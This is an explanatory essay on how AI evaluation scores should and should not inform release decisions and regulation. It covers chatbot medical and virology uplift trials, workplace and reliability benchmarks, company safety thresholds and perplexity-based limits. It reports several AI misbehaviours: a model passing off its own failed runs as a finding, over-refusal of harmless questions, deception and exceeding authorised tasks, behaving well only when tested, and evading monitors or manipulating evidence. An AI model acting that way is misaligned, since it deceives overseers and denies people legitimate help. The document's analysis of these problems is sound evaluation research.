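The figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. A newer model may ask better questions before it suggests anything. The participants also weren't ill, and earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The need to test models with people still applies, because the cheaper tests that Bean and colleagues tried did not reveal the problem.

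### Exam questions and simulated patients

For one of those cheaper tests, a medical exam, Bean and colleagues took 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark, about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got that scenario right. An exam question already contains the facts that a doctor would have to get by questioning the patient.

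The other test replaced each participant with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best action in all ten attempts or in none. Real people were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well, though with only ten scenarios per model, Bean and colleagues couldn't rule out a modest relationship. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected much better results than real people got.

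Simulated customers have similar faults. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in four countries, using agents that handle retail requests (cited in Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American English than for those of standard American English, so a company could overlook the customers its agent serves worst.

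OpenAI replayed real messages to forecast misbehaviour. The same method would let evaluators test a model without inventing patients, but the replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what people would decide to do with that reply.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

In 2025, models outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist-written questions about laboratory work with viruses. Results like this led researchers and governments to worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

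In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any such result what the evaluators measured and which claims that measurement supports. Batalis points out that far more people can pick the capital of Laos from a list of four cities than can name it unprompted. In biology, if a model can find errors that evaluators have added to a published protocol, that isn't direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap. The person may not know which detail went wrong, or may not think to mention it.

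Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about people directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

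The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

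There were some signs of a benefit. On a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without had completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

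The benefit was much larger on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, as they had in the medical trial.

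The move from paper to the laboratory probably explains part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4, but we can't attribute the whole gap to it because the two biology studies also used different tasks and measured success differently. A person with a written problem can give it to the model as written, whereas a person looking at a dish of dying cells has to notice what is wrong and describe it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

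### How the biology results can mislead

A high written score doesn't prove that a model makes novices dangerous. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to those models made no clear difference to the main outcome. Novices often can't phrase a precise question or spot a wrong answer as experts can. The models frequently gave wrong details in one of the core tasks, and participants with models requested the correct materials no more often than those without.

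A high score is still a good reason to investigate. The trial provides no evidence about people with some training, who might gain more because they can tell good advice from bad.

The opposite mistake is to treat the trial as proof that models are safe. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks and 40% of the group with models. Because so few people finished in either group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial could do better. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

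$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 reflects the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If models doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this trial had.

The models have also changed. By December 2026, every model that participants had at the start of the trial was at least 17 months old. Two newer ones were added during the trial, the second in its last week. Since then, people have had more practice with chatbots, and developers have built specialised biology tools on top of them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Average results for paid students may also be a poor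 guide to what a few determined people could do, and those few matter most for the risk of a catastrophe.

Other features of the trial may make the real risk look larger than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into a complete project. The success rates therefore don't measure the share of people who could make a virus at home. The trial is still useful as a baseline for the models of mid-2025. Repeating it with one group using those models and another using current ones would show whether higher scores on written tests have led to more success in the laboratory.

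### Scores on a research group's own work

An employer who wants to hand over a whole job to a model needs different evidence, because nobody will be there to complete or correct the model's work. Epoch AI has tried models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks. Graders used the same requirements they would apply to an employee, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could automate the task.

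Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met the staff standard on any task in the second round, held in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 was behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, but both averaged 65% on the tasks.

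These comparisons depend on very few tasks. If the November round also had 11, a model that averaged 82% would lose about 15 points by scoring zero on two of them. So the gap is weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model in general, and an employer with different work might find the reverse. It is stronger evidence that models tied on the index can perform differently on a particular employer's work.

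A model that scores 65% may have done less than two-thirds of the job, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one of the paper's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Epoch would have had to reject the write-up even if everything else in it had been excellent.

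The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain, however much of the work they take over.

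The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. It measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges consider a model's work at least as good as a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5% when the index appeared to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the models that Epoch tested. This kind of figure should matter most to a client who wants finished work. But neither test measures what a person can do with a model's help. A designer might save hours by starting from a draft that meets 65% of the requirements, or might lose time finding its mistakes. Epoch would need a trial with its own staff to find out which.

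### Getting an easy question right every time

A model can also succeed on some attempts and fail on others at work that is well within its abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure this. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout.

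Every model answered each question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% for a single try. If four of those six answers are drawn at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only 33%. For the strictest measure, Kelly and colleagues multiply together the chances for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

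| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 97.8% | 91.2% | The model usually answers such a question correctly |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97.9% | 94.2% | The model can find the answer, if someone can recognise it |
| Right on all four tries | 97.5% | 87.8% | The model answers this exact question dependably |
| Right on all 16 tries across a family | 92.4% | 63.0% | The model handles this kind of question dependably |

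The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on one try but 29 points apart when every try has to succeed. About four of those points come from Opus 5.5 refusing some harmless questions.

Models with the same single-try score can fail in different ways. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time. If its mistakes fall at random, it will get all 16 tries right in $0.98^{16}$, or 72%, of families. If it always fails the same 11 questions and no others, it can get 92% of families entirely right. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the second case, since its scores for one try and for four in a row are almost the same. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because these models solve at least one question in nearly every family. That seems too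 generous for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets a few particular questions wrong almost every time, so asking again wouldn't help.

These results don't give the error rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one screening model got wrong, although 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The results don't show that people are more reliable either. The researchers didn't ask anyone the same question 16 times, and in one attempt human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right. That was fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four raters could answer.

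Where the mistakes occur may be the most useful result for someone who works with a model. About 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Across question types, people tended to struggle where models did well (rank correlation −0.64). Raters were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models.

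A person who judges a model as they would a colleague will therefore trust it in the wrong places. Someone who has watched it solve a difficult logic puzzle may let it count the boxes in a photograph of a warehouse without checking the result. If they do check, they can catch a miscount in seconds, and the two together may be more reliable than the model alone. The patients in the Oxford trial had a much harder job, because they had to recognise the right diagnosis among several plausible ones. Repeated tries wouldn't have helped them much, since a correct fourth answer is useful only to someone who can tell that the first three were wrong.

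## How scores should enter release decisions and law

Even with a valid test of whether a model is dangerous, a company can't decide whether to release the model from the test result alone. The decision also depends on how common dangerous models are, how often the test misses one, and how much harm a miss would do compared with the good a safe model would bring.

### From a test result to a release

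Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10%, or 100, are dangerous. The test catches 80% of those and clears 90% of the rest, so 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass. A model that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 20/830, or 2.4%. In general,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)c}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of models that are dangerous, $s$ is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and $c$ is the share of safe models that it clears. If releasing a safe model brings a benefit $B$ and releasing a dangerous one does a net harm $H$, releasing a model that passed is better than withholding it when

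$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{(1-\pi)c}{\pi(1-s)}$$

Here the right-hand side is 810/20, so release is justified only if the harm is less than about 40 times the benefit. Now suppose the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because many of them detect the test and behave well during it. The company sees the same passing result, but the chance that the model is dangerous is 6.9%, and the limit falls to 13.5 times the benefit.

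| Situation | Chance that the model is dangerous | Release is justified if the harm is less than |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 9 times the benefit |
| Passes a test that catches 40% | 6.9% | 13.5 times |
| Passes a test that catches 80% | 2.4% | 40.5 times |
| Passes the same test, but 30% of models are dangerous | 8.7% | 10.5 times |
| Fails the test that catches 80% | 47% | 1.1 times |

If 10% of models are dangerous, the better test affects the decision only when the harm is between 1.1 and 40.5 times the benefit. Below that range, the company should release a model even if it fails the test, and above it, the company should withhold a model even if it passes. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the harm relative to the benefit is far above that range. If the harm were 10,000 times the benefit, the test would have to miss fewer than one in about 1,200 dangerous models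 for a pass to justify release.

Companies usually have a third option, releasing the model with safeguards. Suppose a filter prevents 90% of the harm but blocks enough legitimate requests to lose 20% of the benefit. The limit for a model that passed the test then rises from 40.5 to 324, a larger increase than doubling the test's catch rate produced.

The model's score doesn't provide any of the other inputs. Nobody has a large sample of advanced models known to be dangerous, so the 10% is a judgement. A company can estimate the catch rate by deliberately training dangerous models and testing them, though models that became dangerous by accident may be harder to spot. People will also disagree about $H$ and $B$. The company gets much of the benefit while people outside it bear most of the harm, which is one reason to have laws about release decisions.

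### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can use benchmarks to assess this, but they also presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

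The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, and how many businesses and other users the model reaches. The annex names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, but it directs regulators to consider, for example, how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.

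The construct here is high-impact capability, the main metric is computing power, and the decision is whether to impose extra duties. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't prohibit release. A company wrongly covered by the rule does some unnecessary work, and it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A crude metric is easier to defend when a false alarm does so little harm. The definition of high-impact capability is also comparative, so it suits the ranking view, provided the benchmarks aren't saturated.

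Thresholds based on computing power go out of date, however. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. If his figure covers all the training that California counts, those models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can correct mistakes by using its power to designate models.

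### Company thresholds when a test can't rule out a danger

The leading companies set their own thresholds, which mostly describe what a model could help someone do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches them.

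Benchmarks are most useful for these thresholds when models score badly. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it probably can't guide a beginner through the whole job. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by such upper bounds on risk. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer provides an upper bound, and the company loses its evidence that the model is safe. The high score still doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

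All three companies have responded to this problem by adding safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. That August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after the model reached an alert threshold for help with weapons. Each company changed how it released its model in response to tests that couldn't settle the question. This was reasonable, because safeguards can make a release acceptable when a passing score alone wouldn't.

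A company could also replace the saturated benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as open questions in mathematics. These problems have no answer key to leak, but they are a poor substitute for a test of whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving up fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's original version defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong argument for safety instead. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and declines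 to follow those recommendations unilaterally because less careful rivals might simply overtake a developer that paused alone. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Even a threshold that includes a number can require a lot of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in resources, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

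*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic came close to this threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. No measurement of scientific progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

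On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the announcement concerned the company's overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast is reasonable because by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it has already happened. But Anthropic has redacted some of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

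### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, can also stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

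Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra needed less evidence than claiming that it would deceive its users. Tests can make a model look worse than it is, as Hsu and Arnesen found with OpenAI's agents. In the worked example, 53% of the models that fail are safe, yet the company should withhold them all if the harm would be even slightly greater than the benefit. OpenAI also lost only part of the model's value, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a better model is only a few weeks away, even a small risk can outweigh the benefit of an immediate release.

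Withholding a model does less good if the company merely retests it until it passes. If each model in the example gets three independent tries, a dangerous one has a 49% chance of passing at least once, since $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 2.4% to 5.1%, and the harm limit falls from 40 times the benefit to about 18. Retraining between attempts helps only if it makes the model safer and not just better at the test (Goodhart's law). To interpret a pass, outsiders therefore need to know how many versions failed first.

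OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new rules that require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. This is sensible because a model can also do harm inside the company, and the acceptable risk differs at each step.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

Capability thresholds apply to one company at a time. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits for all the leading laboratories and suggested perplexity as the metric.

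A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Then $L$ is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers usually report $L$, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

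In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own loss figures. The test text was a set of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 if they use natural logarithms. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

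Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor models well enough, for instance with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The best argument for this proposal is that nobody can write a benchmark for an unforeseen ability, whereas a general measure of progress might still give warning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

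In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limiting how far AI can surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles: limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers must show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

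Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he doubts that it should be the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

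| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Because lower loss is better, a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. A limit of 145 on the index would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. He also worries that companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely.

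Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could cut the pace of progress roughly in half at most. Companies would concentrate on the methods the limit leaves open, so they could make more progress than the past rate suggests.

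Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.81. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. The companies would also need to use the same text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

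OpenAI's perplexity measurements may not be fully comparable even across its own models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that the set of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several, and wants other companies to publish theirs.

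The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest, which is easier to see when each argument is split into its parts.

| Part | OpenAI's proposal | Kaplan's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | General intelligence, including abilities nobody has foreseen | Capability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research |
| Metric | Loss on unseen text, with other measurements | An index such as Epoch's, direct tests against safety monitors, and a measure of how far AI speeds up research |
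| Decision use | Stop at shared limits until people can monitor models well enough | Pace development so that AI doesn't improve itself without human oversight |

Kaplan's figures weaken the link between the metric and the construct. A model with a high loss may still be very capable, so staying above the limit isn't evidence of safety. Falling below it would still be a good reason to examine a model more closely. If regulators used perplexity only to add scrutiny, never to excuse a model from it, the example of o3 would be a much weaker objection. The objection about incentives would remain, because companies could still avoid the extra scrutiny by relying on reinforcement learning.

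OpenAI wants to make the limit conditional on whether people can monitor a model, but neither loss nor an index of capability measures this. Two models with a loss of 0.70 might differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they write down. Kaplan's direct tests of whether models can evade monitors are more relevant to the decision, but a model that recognises such a test might hide what it can do. Kaplan therefore also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories, where they could verify the measurements on models that the public can't use.

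### Validity cases

A regulator who can't rely on one score could ask the company for its whole argument. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a *Validity Case* for AI systems that affect people's access to work, healthcare and other services. An institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the uses they support. Independent reviewers examine the case, and the institution monitors the system in use.

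Kane's argument for a test score has much the same structure, but a Validity Case also specifies what happens when the evidence falls short. The institution may have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer who uses software to predict how long applicants would stay in a job, and rejects those with low forecasts as lacking diligence. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't measure diligence, because people leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers. The employer would have to drop the claim about diligence, and might have to reconsider the applicants it had rejected.

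European lawmakers have treated doubts about a measurement as grounds for banning a use of it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, cites the scientific limitations of these systems.

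Mukundan and colleagues wrote about services, but two of their principles are useful for release decisions. One is that a benefit should count only as far as evidence supports it. Companies often test carefully for harm but assume the benefit. If a hospital's chatbot leaves patients no better off, then $B$ is close to zero and even a small risk is too much.

The other principle is that when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities, reviewers should ask whether the action is justified across the whole range. Suppose the company knows only that its test catches between 40% and 80% of dangerous models, so the limit on acceptable harm is between 13.5 and 40.5 times the benefit. If the harm would be 10 times the benefit, the company can release a model that passes, whatever the catch rate is within that range. At 50 times, it should withhold the model. In both cases, more testing to narrow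 the range would waste money because it wouldn't change the decision. At 25 times, the decision depends on the catch rate, so the company should measure it more precisely or add safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar case for an advanced model, arguing through eight numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable. Two of the claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A critic can dispute one claim and see which others depend on it, which is impossible with a bare score.

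A long document can look more convincing than its evidence deserves. The company chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and decides what to redact. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, models might be able to manipulate the evidence. The strength of a case therefore depends on the reviewers' access and their freedom to reject it. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies eventually decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

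### Evaluation Cards

Reviewers also need to know exactly what produced each score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines information about benchmarks, models and test runs in one record and gives every result a five-level path. For example, "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark, as published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who compared that figure with a score on the full benchmark would be comparing different tests.

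Each card also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score, and differences that make scores hard to compare. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards look for.
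- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The third figure matters most for release decisions because it means outsiders have hardly any independent results to check a developer's against. The fourth is a less certain guide to the field because it covers only the few results that more than one organisation reported, and people may be more likely to repeat a test they distrust. Software collects much of the documentation automatically, so the second figure may also include information that exists but that the software didn't find.

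The cards are easier to adopt than earlier checklists because they draw on existing sources, so evaluators don't have to fill in another long form. But a company can leave out an awkward detail and still have a card. Even a complete card wouldn't establish that a test measures what its name suggests. The company's refusal test, for example, could have a perfect card despite its faulty scorer. Cards work best as an appendix to a validity case, where reviewers can check whether the company cites the score its argument depends on.

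### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold lets companies plan and lets outsiders see whether they have kept to it. It also binds managers in advance, before a launch is close and they are most tempted to find reasons to go ahead. Its greatest advantage is probably that rivals can agree on it. Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A company that stops on its own judgement can't be sure that others will do the same and can't easily check their reasoning, whereas a shared threshold gives them all the same stopping point.

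Numerical thresholds go out of date or measure the wrong thing. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations may miss some of the most advanced models, and a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3. A threshold also doesn't bind a company for long if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years and removed its commitment to pause in that time. It gave reasons for the changes, some of them good. A law is harder to change, which protects it from commercial pressure but also keeps its mistakes in force for longer.

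A company that relies on judgement can consider everything it knows, including that a saturated test no longer rules anything out. Anthropic used judgement to act on expected progress before it appeared in benchmark scores. A less careful company could use the same freedom to explain away a bad result, and the people who make the judgement often have a stake in the release.

It is probably best to fix the procedure in law and let reviewers judge the evidence. Lawmakers could require a company to submit a case whenever a model crosses any of several thresholds, such as those for computing power, loss or a capability index. Regulators could also require a case for a model that crossed none of them if they had other reasons to worry about it, much as the Commission can already designate models below its threshold. The company would state in advance which results would stop the release, and would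 report every version that failed. Outside reviewers would then decide whether the case was good enough.

The rules should also specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, because with the most capable models it often will be. If the harm would be a few times the benefit, regulators could let the release go ahead and monitor the model in use. If the harm would be thousands of times the benefit, the company should have to add safeguards or wait, even if the model passed. Reviewers can't apply either rule without the underlying data. METR could calculate the figure of 1.97 only because Anthropic let it read the unredacted report.
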